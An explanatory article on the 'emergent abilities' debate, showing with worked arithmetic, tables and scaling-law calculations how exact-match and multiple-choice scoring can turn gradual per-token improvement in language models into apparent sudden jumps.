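# Why exact-match scoring makes gradual gains in token accuracy look like a sudden jump

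## Exact match and the sudden abilities it seemed to reveal

Exact match is a scoring rule for tests of language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. An answer earns 1 if it matches the target completely and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is the average over all the questions. In the early 2020s, researchers who compared small and large models under this and similar rules reported that on some tasks the score stayed near zero across many increases in model size, then climbed steeply over the next one or two. These abilities came to be called emergent. Some researchers soon suspected that the scoring rule produced much of the suddenness, since a model can improve steadily at each piece of an answer long before it gets whole answers right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes the dispute as still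 open.

### How a model answers a sum

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens is added to the end of the text. The model repeats this with the longer text until it produces a marker that ends the answer.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, gives "What is 48 plus 76?" as a sample question. The answer is 124. If each digit is one token and we ignore the end marker, the answer length L (the number of tokens that must all be right) is three. Treating each digit as one token is a simplification, because models with fixed vocabularies split large numbers unpredictably, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior*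 (2023).

Now suppose a middling model gives the opening 1 a probability of 0.90. After that 1, it gives the correct 2 a probability of 0.40 and an incorrect second 1, the result of dropping the carry from 8 plus 6, a probability of 0.50. After 12, it gives the final 4 a probability of 0.80. These numbers are invented, but Brown and colleagues often found a missing carry when they examined GPT-3's wrong answers. The figures 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80 are token probabilities. We write a token probability as p, which always means the probability of the correct token when everything before it is correct.

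Per-token loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average penalty over the positions. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The same figures give penalties of 0.11, 0.92 and 0.22 and a loss of about 0.41, most of which comes from the one digit that depends on the carry.

Probabilities alone do not fix what the model writes. That takes a rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so this model would write 1, then another 1, then very probably 4, and would answer 114 on every attempt. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Of the sampled answers that begin with 1, four in ten would go on to the correct 2. (Papers often label the two methods by a setting called temperature, which is 0 for greedy decoding and 1 for plain sampling.)

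### The same wrong answer under two kinds of score

Under exact match, an answer of 114 scores zero, the same as 57 or a blank. The rule is appealing for arithmetic because people who ask for a sum need every digit to be right.

A partial-credit score is any score that rises when part of the answer becomes right or more probable. One example is token edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target. By this measure, 114 is one edit away from 124, and 57 is three edits away from it. Different scores can disagree about which answers are near the target. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, its answer is one edit from the target but wrong by 7,000.

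Per-token loss also gives partial credit, and it is a finer measure because it registers changes that don't show up in the written answer. If a slightly larger model raises the probability of the correct 2 from 0.40 to 0.45 and lowers that of the incorrect 1 to 0.46, its loss is 0.38 instead of 0.41. Under greedy decoding it still answers 114, so its exact-match score is still zero. Its token accuracy, the share of positions where the most probable token is correct, also stays at two in three, which is why token accuracy and token probability need separate names.

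### Loss, size and the logarithmic axis

To study the effect of size, researchers train a family of models that share a design but differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. This count is the model size N. The GPT-3 family has eight members, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. On an ordinary axis, the seven smaller models would fall in roughly the leftmost thirteenth of the graph. A logarithmic axis spreads them out because multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion.

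There is also a better reason for the choice. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured per-token loss on ordinary web text and found that it follows a power law in model size when neither data nor training time holds the model back:

loss = (N_c / N)^a, with a ≈ 0.076,

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way it cuts text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Equal steps along the logarithmic axis therefore bring equal percentage cuts. If the loss axis is logarithmic as well, the points fall on a straight line, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation at the upper end, though they noted that the line must flatten before loss reaches zero. This is what people mean when they say that loss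 falls smoothly with size: the measured points lie so close to a simple curve that small models give a usable forecast for larger ones. Why the curve should be a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

The law describes average loss over a vast mixture of text. Sums are a tiny part of that mixture, so loss on sums need not follow the law.

### From GPT-3's arithmetic to "emergent abilities"

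Brown and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each and required exact answers. In the main experiment, they put a few solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting) and did no further training. The 175-billion-parameter model solved every two-digit addition, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. Memorization could not explain much of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

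Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made the contrast between this result and the smooth fall of loss the theme of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Every model under 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, a curve they compared to a hockey stick. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent holds at that scale, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters should have lowered average loss by only about 18%. Ganguli and colleagues saw no contradiction, because single data points vary more than broad means. They wrote that daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages for the same reason.

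BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, widened the search in the same year with 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Scores rose steadily with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped. Srivastava and colleagues, who published the benchmark, called this pattern "breakthrough" behaviour and devised an index for it.

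The usual name for these abilities, "emergent", comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above that level. For a sum with an exact answer, random guessing scores practically zero. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a score is near enough to random guessing is a matter of judgement. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into emergent, smoothly improving, flat and other, and settled the labels by agreement.

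They also warned against treating the threshold as a fixed property of the ability. On BIG-bench arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA family did so only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. The threshold is imprecise even within one model family. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy was 8%, though it rose to 80% at larger scale.

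### Steep, discontinuous, unpredictable

Descriptions of these curves often conflate abruptness, discontinuity and unpredictability. Ganguli and colleagues write that capabilities can appear "abruptly and discontinuously", and elsewhere that they emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly". But a curve can be steep without being discontinuous, and people can sometimes forecast a discontinuity accurately.

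Steepness is the easiest of these to measure, though it depends partly on the graph's axis. When model size is on a logarithmic axis, GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition stay low and then rise sharply. On an ordinary axis, the same scores (under 1%, 8% and 80%) fall fairly close to a straight line, because the last step adds 162 billion parameters and the one before it adds about 7 billion. The BIG-bench index avoids this problem by using only the order of the models by size. It divides the gap between the best and worst scores by a typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the index is 8.5. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3.

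Discontinuity is a stronger claim. It means that the score would skip intermediate values no matter how finely one varied the model size. No published curve of this kind can establish that, because there are too few models. The GPT-3 family has no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so any line drawn between those two sizes is interpolated.

Whether anyone could have predicted the rise depends on both the shape of the curve and what the forecaster knows. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a shallow curve that wanders up and down may be impossible to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues infer that abilities "absent in smaller models" are "not predictable from smaller models". That inference is sound for a forecaster who has only the flat part of the score, but someone with a second measurement that changes while the score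 stays flat might do better.

### Who first suspected the scoring rule

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues made such a measurement in 2020, before the word "emergent" caught on. In an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, they asked models of the GPT-3 family for 6 times 4 and recorded the probability of each possible answer. Loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, while the ranking of the answers changed in what they called "phases of learning". The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. They drew no conclusion about scoring rules.

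According to Berti and colleagues, the 2022 BIG-bench paper by Srivastava and colleagues found that some abrupt jumps in performance disappeared under smoother scores that allow partial credit. It also found that cross-entropy need not jump where accuracy does, and suggested that the choice of score might be partly responsible for the jumps.

The same year, Wei and colleagues wrote that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To check, they plotted loss alongside the usual score for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's ability had seemed to emerge. On all six, loss fell as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, even though their scores stayed close to chance. They concluded that the small models had been improving in ways the usual scores did not capture.

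They called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for the sudden jumps. They could not predict from the loss curves where a jump would come, and on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at about that point. Three written tasks still showed a jump under scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for matching words. Many of the abilities on their list came from multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to produce a long answer without error.

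Nobody had calculated how large the effect should be until Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, did so in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They started from a power law for per-token loss, converted loss into the probability of a correct token, and raised that probability to the power of the number of tokens in the answer. For the same model outputs, their formula gave a gradual curve for edit distance and a sudden one for exact match. They tested its predictions on GPT-3's arithmetic, BIG-bench's published results and image-recognition networks. They credited Srivastava and colleagues with the original observation and described their own work as making it testable.

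They went further than their predecessors, claiming that the choice of score was "likely wholly responsible" for the emergent abilities reported so far, though they added that larger models might yet show real ones. They also named two other things that make a jump look sharper. If a test has too few questions, researchers cannot distinguish very low accuracy from zero (with 2,000 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest score above zero is 0.05%). If a model family has too few large models, the rising part of the curve has almost no data points.

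## Why a fully correct answer is a product of token probabilities

Schaeffer and colleagues raised the probability of a correct token to the power of the answer length. This formula combines the exact rule that the probability of sampling a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities with the simplifying assumption that those probabilities are all equal. Most of the formula's problems come from the assumption, so it helps to treat the two separately.

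### The chain rule

Take again the model that gave 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80 when it added 48 and 76. Suppose it samples 1,000 answers. About 900 of them begin with 1, about 360 of those continue with 2, and about 288 of those go on to 4. Ignoring the end marker for now, the probability of 124 is therefore

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.288.

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, derive the general rule by working backwards from the last token. The probability of a sequence of L tokens is the probability of its first L − 1 tokens multiplied by the probability of the last token given those. The same split applies to the first L − 1 tokens, and repeating it down to the first token gives

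P(target) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L.

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first token given the question, and each later factor is the probability of the next correct token given the question and all the correct tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every model and every answer.

The chain rule doesn't require the tokens to be independent. Suppose the right answer is 24, and a model answers 24 half the time and 13 the other half. The model always follows a 2 with a 4, so the chain rule gives the probability of a correct answer as 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Each digit is right half the time, so treating the digits as independent would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

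Schaeffer and colleagues derived their formula by assuming that each token is right or wrong independently of the others, and they admitted in a footnote that this is untrue. But multiplying the probabilities doesn't require independence. Each factor is the probability that a token is correct given that all earlier tokens are correct, so the product already accounts for any dependence between tokens. What the model would write after a wrong token doesn't affect the exact-match score, because the answer is already wrong.

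The rule as stated describes sampling at a temperature of 1. A model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total so that they sum to 1, a standard formula that *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) sets out. Sampling at temperature 1 uses these probabilities unchanged. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains that drawing one token after another from them is equivalent to drawing a whole sequence from the model's distribution over sequences. At any other temperature, the software first divides the raw scores by the temperature. The product rule still holds, but the probabilities being multiplied no longer match those behind the per-token loss. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a model gets a given question either always right or always wrong.

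The model also has to stop in the right place, so the product includes the probability of the end marker, as in the set-up of *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026). If our model follows 124 with the end marker 95% of the time, the probability of an exact match is 0.288 × 0.95, or about 0.274, and L is four instead of three. Schaeffer and colleagues ignored answers that are too long or too short because they had no good model of how often these occur. Including the end marker's probability accounts for both kinds of error. A model that writes 1240 has put a 0 where the marker belongs, and a model that stops after 12 has put the marker where the 4 belongs.

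Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which connects it to per-token loss. Leaving the end marker aside again, the penalties on 1, 2 and 4 were 0.11, 0.92 and 0.22. Before rounding they add up to 1.245, and e to the power −1.245 is 0.288, the same probability as before. Since the sum of the penalties is L times their average, the chain rule can also take the form

P(target) = exp(−L × mean per-token loss on the target).

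This is as exact as the product, but it uses the loss on this particular answer, not the average loss over web text that Kaplan and colleagues tracked.

The formula lets a researcher calculate the probability of a correct answer without sampling one from the model. A single pass over a complete text yields the log-probability of every token in it, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. The researcher can append the correct answer to the question and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the answer has a probability of one in a billion, sampling would take about a billion attempts on average to produce it once.

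The slightly larger model from the earlier example gave the correct 2 a probability of 0.45. It did no better than the smaller model under greedy decoding, but under sampling its chance of writing 124 is 32.4%, compared with 28.8% for the smaller model.

### One p for every token

Real answers contain easy and hard tokens, and real tests contain easy and hard questions. The short formula,

A = p^L,

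ignores both facts. It assumes that every token of every answer has the same probability p, and that every answer has L tokens. For a single answer, some value of p always makes the formula exact, namely the geometric mean of the factors. For 124 this is about 0.66, and 0.66 cubed is about 0.288. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is 0.70, which would give 0.343. Over a whole test with questions of mixed difficulty, the formula is an approximation.

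In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues call the assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false" but say that modelling how errors depend on each other is beyond their scope. To derive the formula, they also replace the average score with the exponential of the average logarithm of the score, although the logarithm of a zero score is minus infinity. They acknowledge that this approximation is crude. It is unnecessary for a single answer, because the chain rule gives the product directly.

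The value of p also depends on how the model's vocabulary splits text into tokens. Most vocabularies are built by repeatedly merging neighbouring symbols that often occur together. In an example from Baptista and colleagues, two merges shorten a string of eight letters to three tokens. If a vocabulary happened to contain 124 as a single token, a model with the same chance of getting our sum right would have p = 0.288 and L = 1, instead of p = 0.66 and L = 3. Comparing p between two models therefore makes sense only if they split the answers in the same way.

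With those cautions, this is what the formula gives for exact-match accuracy:

| Token probability p | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.098% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ % |
| 0.7 | 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ % |
| 0.8 | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 0.0014% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.52% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 36.4% |
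| 0.99 | 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

A model with p = 0.9 gets about 59% of five-token answers right but only about 0.5% of fifty-token answers, though its accuracy on each token is the same. The last column shows how long a score can stay near zero as p rises. On a test of 2,000 questions, the size that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, a model with p = 0.8 would get an average of 0.03 fifty-token answers right, so its reported score would almost certainly be zero. At p = 0.9 it would get about ten right, and at p = 0.99 about 1,210.

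The figures in the left-hand column are token probabilities, not token accuracies. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of how well models rebuild text from a compressed form, reports that 99% token accuracy did not guarantee a correct reconstruction once the model had to continue from its own output. In a text of 100 tokens, 99% accuracy means that the model's top choice is wrong at one position, so greedy decoding fails on every attempt. A model that sampled the correct token with probability 0.99 at each of the 100 positions would succeed on about 37% of attempts.

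### Where the curve rises

Multiplying p by 1.01 multiplies A by 1.01^L, as long as p stays below 1. This factor is 1.05 for five tokens, 1.10 for ten and 1.64 for fifty. When A is tiny, even a large factor adds little in absolute terms. With fifty tokens, a 1% relative gain from p = 0.5 leaves the score indistinguishable from zero on any test, while the same relative gain from p = 0.95 raises it from 7.7% to 12.7%.

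The slope of the curve makes the same point in absolute terms. Differentiating p^L gives

slope = L × p^(L−1),

which is the number of percentage points that A gains for each extra point of p. With ten tokens, one extra point of p adds about 0.02 points to A when p is 0.5, and between 6 and 7 points when p is 0.95. Up to p = 0.77, exact match improves more slowly than the token probability underneath it, and beyond that it improves faster. With fifty tokens the changeover comes at p = 0.92.

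Every curve in the table runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so its average slope is 1 whatever the answer's length. For a longer answer, the curve stays near 0 until p is higher and then rises more steeply.

One way to locate the rise is to ask when A reaches one half. Solving p^L = 1/2 gives

p = 2^(−1/L),

or 0.5, 0.871, 0.933 and 0.986 for answers of 1, 5, 10 and 50 tokens. It is easier to see the pattern in the error rate, 1 − p. For all but the shortest answers, the error rate at the half-way point is close to 0.69 divided by L, so doubling the length of the answer halves the error rate that the model can afford. The space for the rise shrinks in the same way. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% between p = 0.79 and p = 0.99 with ten tokens, and between p = 0.955 and p = 0.998 with fifty.

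*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an answer has k fields and the model gets each one right independently with probability s, a partial-credit score equal to the expected share of correct fields is s. The probability of an exact match is s^k, which is lower than s unless k is 1 or s is 0 or 1.

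The proposition also describes the flat stretch. For any score η that you regard as negligible, exact match stays below η as long as s is below η^(1/k). The rest of the rise happens in an interval of width 1 − η^(1/k), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If 1% counts as negligible, exact match is negligible up to s = 0.63 with ten fields and up to s = 0.91 with fifty. Assuming independence keeps both parts of the proposition simple, but the s^k formula requires only that each field has probability s of being right when the earlier ones are right.

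None of these curves contains a jump. Their slope never exceeds L, so a change in p changes A by at most L times as much. For a fifty-token answer, increasing p by 0.02 percentage points increases A by at most one percentage point. If p changes continuously with model size, A does too, and testing more closely spaced model sizes would show intermediate values of A where there appeared to be a jump. A discontinuity appears only in the limit of infinitely long answers, where A is 0 for every p below 1.

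Much of the apparent suddenness also disappears on a different graph. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log A = L × log p,

so a plot of log A against log p is a straight line with slope L. Suppose that p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then from 0.7 to 0.98. Each step multiplies p by 1.4. With ten-token answers, each step also multiplies A by about 29, first from 0.098% to 2.8% and then from 2.8% to 81.7%. On an ordinary axis, the first gain is under 3 points and the second is 79. On logarithmic axes they are the same size.

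Some researchers now fit the logarithm of accuracy for similar reasons. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the negative logarithm of benchmark accuracy as a sum of power laws in model size and training data, by analogy with the laws for loss. The analogy is exact under the product rule, because the negative logarithm of A is L times the per-token loss. However, a measured score of zero has no logarithm, so it can't be plotted until someone runs more attempts or reads the probability from the model.

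### Multiple choice bends progress differently

Multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual progress, because the model earns 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues treated the two scores as different kinds of distortion, calling exact match nonlinear and the multiple-choice score discontinuous.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describe how probabilities become a multiple-choice score. The evaluator converts each option's log-probability into a probability, then divides it by the total for all the options so that the results sum to 1. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice. If the correct option has a share of 0.34 and its strongest rival has 0.36, the model scores 0. If the two shares are swapped,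 it scores 1, and raising the correct option's share further doesn't change the score.

This is a cut-off on one quantity, the lead of the correct option over its strongest rival, and it does not depend on answer length. Alpay and Alakkad prove that a score with a cut-off can jump from 0 to 1 even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. A product cannot jump this way, because small enough steps in p always produce small steps in A.

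A score can involve both a product and a cut-off. A multiple-choice option may be several tokens long, in which case its probability is itself a product. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a scoring method that adjusts the probability of each option's text for its length in characters, then checks whether the correct option has the highest adjusted probability. The rival options' probabilities are products too, so long options do not push the score towards zero as long answers do under exact match. A model guessing at random among four options will still be right about a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding combines the product and the cut-off differently. It applies a cut-off at every token, and exact match then requires the model to pass all of them.

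A multiple-choice score also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options, which makes no difference to the product in exact match. If the correct option stays at 0.30 while the most likely wrong option falls from 0.40 to 0.28, with the difference spread over the other options, the score can change from 0 to 1 without any gain on the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that this matters in practice on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. On about 90% of its questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. After they divided the correct option's probability by the total for the available options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high.

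*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a multiple-choice score as the probability that a hidden, gradually changing quantity exceeds a threshold. The average score over a whole test rises gradually if different questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, but steeply if many cross at about the same size. Under exact match with a common token probability p, the average rises steeply near p = 1 when the answers are long, even if all the questions are equally hard.

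The product p^L can explain only the jumps that appear under exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the abilities researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-bench appeared under either exact match or the multiple-choice score, and that the multiple-choice score was the more common of the two. If the scoring rule also causes the multiple-choice jumps, it must do so through the cut-off, and shortening the answers would not remove them.

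## How smooth scaling becomes an apparent threshold

Published graphs of emergent abilities plot accuracy against model size, and p^L says nothing about size until we know how p depends on N. Schaeffer and colleagues filled the gap with their power law for per-token loss, which they wrote as N/c raised to a negative power, α. With a positive exponent a instead, the same law reads

loss = (c/N)^a,

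where c is the model size at which the loss equals 1. They did not claim that real tasks follow this law. Their argument needs only a smooth fall in loss, and they used the power law "for illustrative purposes".

Because the loss is −ln p, the token probability is p = exp(−(c/N)^a). Raising it to the power L gives the accuracy curve:

A = exp(−L × (c/N)^a).

The law has no floor, so the loss can fall arbitrarily close to zero. This is reasonable for an addition problem, which has one right answer. In ordinary text, the next word is always somewhat uncertain, so laws for average loss often include a constant floor that remains at any scale. If each token of an answer had such a floor f, accuracy could never exceed exp(−L × f). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a floor of about 0.99 to the average loss of its models. A floor that high would limit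 accuracy on a five-token answer to 0.7%.

### Four model sizes

Suppose the loss is 1 at a billion parameters and a = 0.5, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.32.

| Model size N | Per-token loss | Token probability p | A for L = 5 | A for L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ % |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.73 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 10¹¹ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 61% | 14% |
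| 10¹² | 0.03 | 0.97 | 85% | 53% |

The loss falls by the same proportion at every step, and p rises quickly at first and then levels off. But the twenty-token score is indistinguishable from zero at the smallest size, easy to mistake for zero at the next, and above half at the largest. Anyone who saw only that column would probably report an ability that emerges at around 100 billion parameters.

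The lower end of the curve is flat because the formula contains one exponential inside another. Shrinking the model tenfold multiplies the total penalty on the answer (L times the loss) by 3.2. For a twenty-token answer, the penalty rises from 2 at 10¹¹ parameters to 6.3 at 10¹⁰ and 20 at 10⁹. Accuracy is e raised to the power of minus the penalty, so it falls 75-fold over the first step and almost a millionfold over the second.

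Under the formula, accuracy rises from near zero fairly quickly as the model grows, but approaches 100% much more slowly. In this example, a 21-fold increase in model size raises accuracy from 1% to 37%, but raising it from 37% to 99% takes a further 9,900-fold increase.

### Longer answers delay the rise without steepening it

The table seems to show that longer answers rise more steeply, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that on a logarithmic size axis "one sees a sharp, unpredictable emergent ability on longer sequences". Their own formula implies something slightly different. The next few steps are a calculation from that formula, not a result they reported. Moving L inside the bracket gives

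L × (c/N)^a = (c × L^(1/a) / N)^a.

This is the one-token formula with a larger constant. Reaching a given accuracy on an L-token answer takes a model L^(1/a) times as large as on a one-token answer. On a logarithmic size axis, the L-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right, with the same shape. With a = 0.5, the factor is 25 for five tokens and 400 for twenty. Accuracy reaches 37% at 1 billion parameters for a one-token answer, 25 billion for a five-token answer, and 400 billion for a twenty-token answer.

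We saw earlier that length does steepen the curve of A against p. The two results are compatible because p itself slows down as it nears 1. Compare the two answer lengths at the size where each has an accuracy of one half:

- With five tokens, p is 0.871 there and is rising at a rate of 14 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Each point of p adds 2.9 points to A.
- With twenty tokens, p is 0.966 and is rising at only 3.9 points per tenfold increase. Each point of p adds 10.4 points to A.

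Both products equal 40 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The cancellation is exact for any answer length, so the rate at the half-way mark is always about 80 × a percentage points per tenfold increase. On a linear size axis, the twenty-token curve rises more slowly because it is the five-token curve stretched horizontally by a factor of sixteen.

The curve seems to have a step because researchers test a limited range of model sizes, and answer length determines which part of the curve falls within that range. Between 10⁹ and 10¹² parameters, the one-token curve is past its steepest point and shows steady improvement with diminishing returns. The twenty-token curve is 2.6 powers of ten further to the right, so the same range covers its flat beginning and the first half of its rise.

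The score curve for short answers may have no visible flat section at any model size. A model that has learned only that the next token must be a digit gives each digit a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.3. In our example, the power law reaches that loss at about 190 million parameters, and below that size a digit-guessing model would do better than the law predicts. A one-digit score would therefore start at 10%. Guessing gives a correct five-digit answer only once in 100,000 attempts, so the measured score would almost always be zero. The sideways shift is exact only where the power law holds, and the curves for the shortest answers leave that range first.

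Two other papers contain much of this result. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, gave each answer token its own constant but the same exponent, and arrived at an accuracy of exp(−K/N^a), where K is a sum over the tokens. A longer answer makes K larger and leaves a unchanged. Taking logarithms twice turns their curve into a straight line:

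ln(−ln A) = ln K − a × ln N.

The slope of the line is the exponent a, and length affects only the line's height. Researchers can therefore estimate a from measured accuracies without knowing the token probabilities.

Alpay and Alakkad reach the same factor from a different assumption. They assume that the error rate on each field of an answer is at most a constant divided by a power of scale, and conclude that an exact-match score on k fields reaches a given level at k^(1/a) times the scale a one-field score needs, in our notation. Their proof shows only that the score reaches the level by that scale, although the wording of their proposition implies that it cannot do so earlier. A model could reach it earlier because its error rate may be below the assumed upper limit. Under the power law used here, the factor is exact.

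### How much growth the rise takes

If length does not set the steepness, the exponent must. Accuracy is 10% when L × loss equals 2.303 and 90% when L × loss equals 0.105. The loss therefore has to fall by a factor of 21.9 between those points, whatever the length of the answer. Loss falls as the power a of model size, so the model has to grow by a factor of

21.9^(1/a).

This too is a calculation from the published formula. The table shows the results for several exponents, along with the extra growth, 2^(1/a), needed when the answer doubles in length.

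| Exponent a | Loss left after tenfold growth | Growth from A = 10% to A = 90% | Delay if L doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 22-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 32% | 480-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.25 | 56% | 230,000-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.076 | 84% | 10^17.6-fold | 9,100-fold |

The exponent in the last row is the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted to average loss on web text. Not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary, their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about a two-millionfold increase. A rise that needed 10^17.6-fold growth would look nearly flat in any feasible experiment.

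The power law and the product therefore do not produce a sharp rise by themselves. The GPT-3 models span a 1,400-fold range of sizes, and exact match can climb from 10% to 90% within that range only if a is at least 0.43. For the climb to fit between the two largest models, at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a would have to be about 1.2. Exact match can show something like a jump only if loss on the task's answers falls many times faster than average loss.

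The exponent for average loss may well be too low. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for the irreducible part of the loss, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without one can easily underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two. But even with their exponent doubled to 0.152, the rise still requires almost billionfold growth.

More recent measurements mostly relate loss to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives exponents of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one, and puts the typical value in the literature at about 0.05. We need to convert these to compare them with exponents for model size. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so if researchers increase both in proportion, compute grows as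 the square of model size and the exponent for size is twice the exponent for compute. The 0.065 then becomes 0.13, which still implies growth by a factor of 10^10.

The same paper finds that a single exponent fits its data poorly. The decline is steeper at small scale, with an exponent near 0.115, and becomes shallower at larger scale, with an exponent near 0.032. Zhao concludes that a power law of this kind describes a limited range of scales and is not a universal theorem.

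Illustrations can hide how much depends on the exponent. In March 2026, a Stanford reading group used slides on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper that set the exponent to 10 to show how discontinuous the accuracy curve can look. If the horizontal axis is the natural logarithm of model size, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the model grows by only 36%. If it is the base-10 logarithm, the model has to double. The curve is plotted correctly, but its loss would fall far faster than any measured for average text.

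### How fast loss falls on particular tasks

Average loss is a reasonable first guess at how loss will change on broad kinds of writing, though loss on arithmetic problems may not follow it. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models, loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with loss on web text, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. A task that shows a sharp rise must be an exception to this pattern.

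GPT-3's three-digit addition seems to be an example of such an apparent threshold. The model scored 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. If the formula holds, L times the loss was 2.53 at the smaller size and 0.22 at the larger, so the loss fell elevenfold while the model grew 13.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives a ≈ 0.93. The answer length L and the constant c cancel, so we don't need to know how GPT-3 split its numbers into tokens.

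An exponent of 0.93 is about twelve times the exponent for average loss. If each digit of a three-token answer had the average loss that Kaplan and colleagues' law gives for web text at those two model sizes, accuracy would have risen only from 0.3% to 0.8%, which is too small a gain to look emergent.

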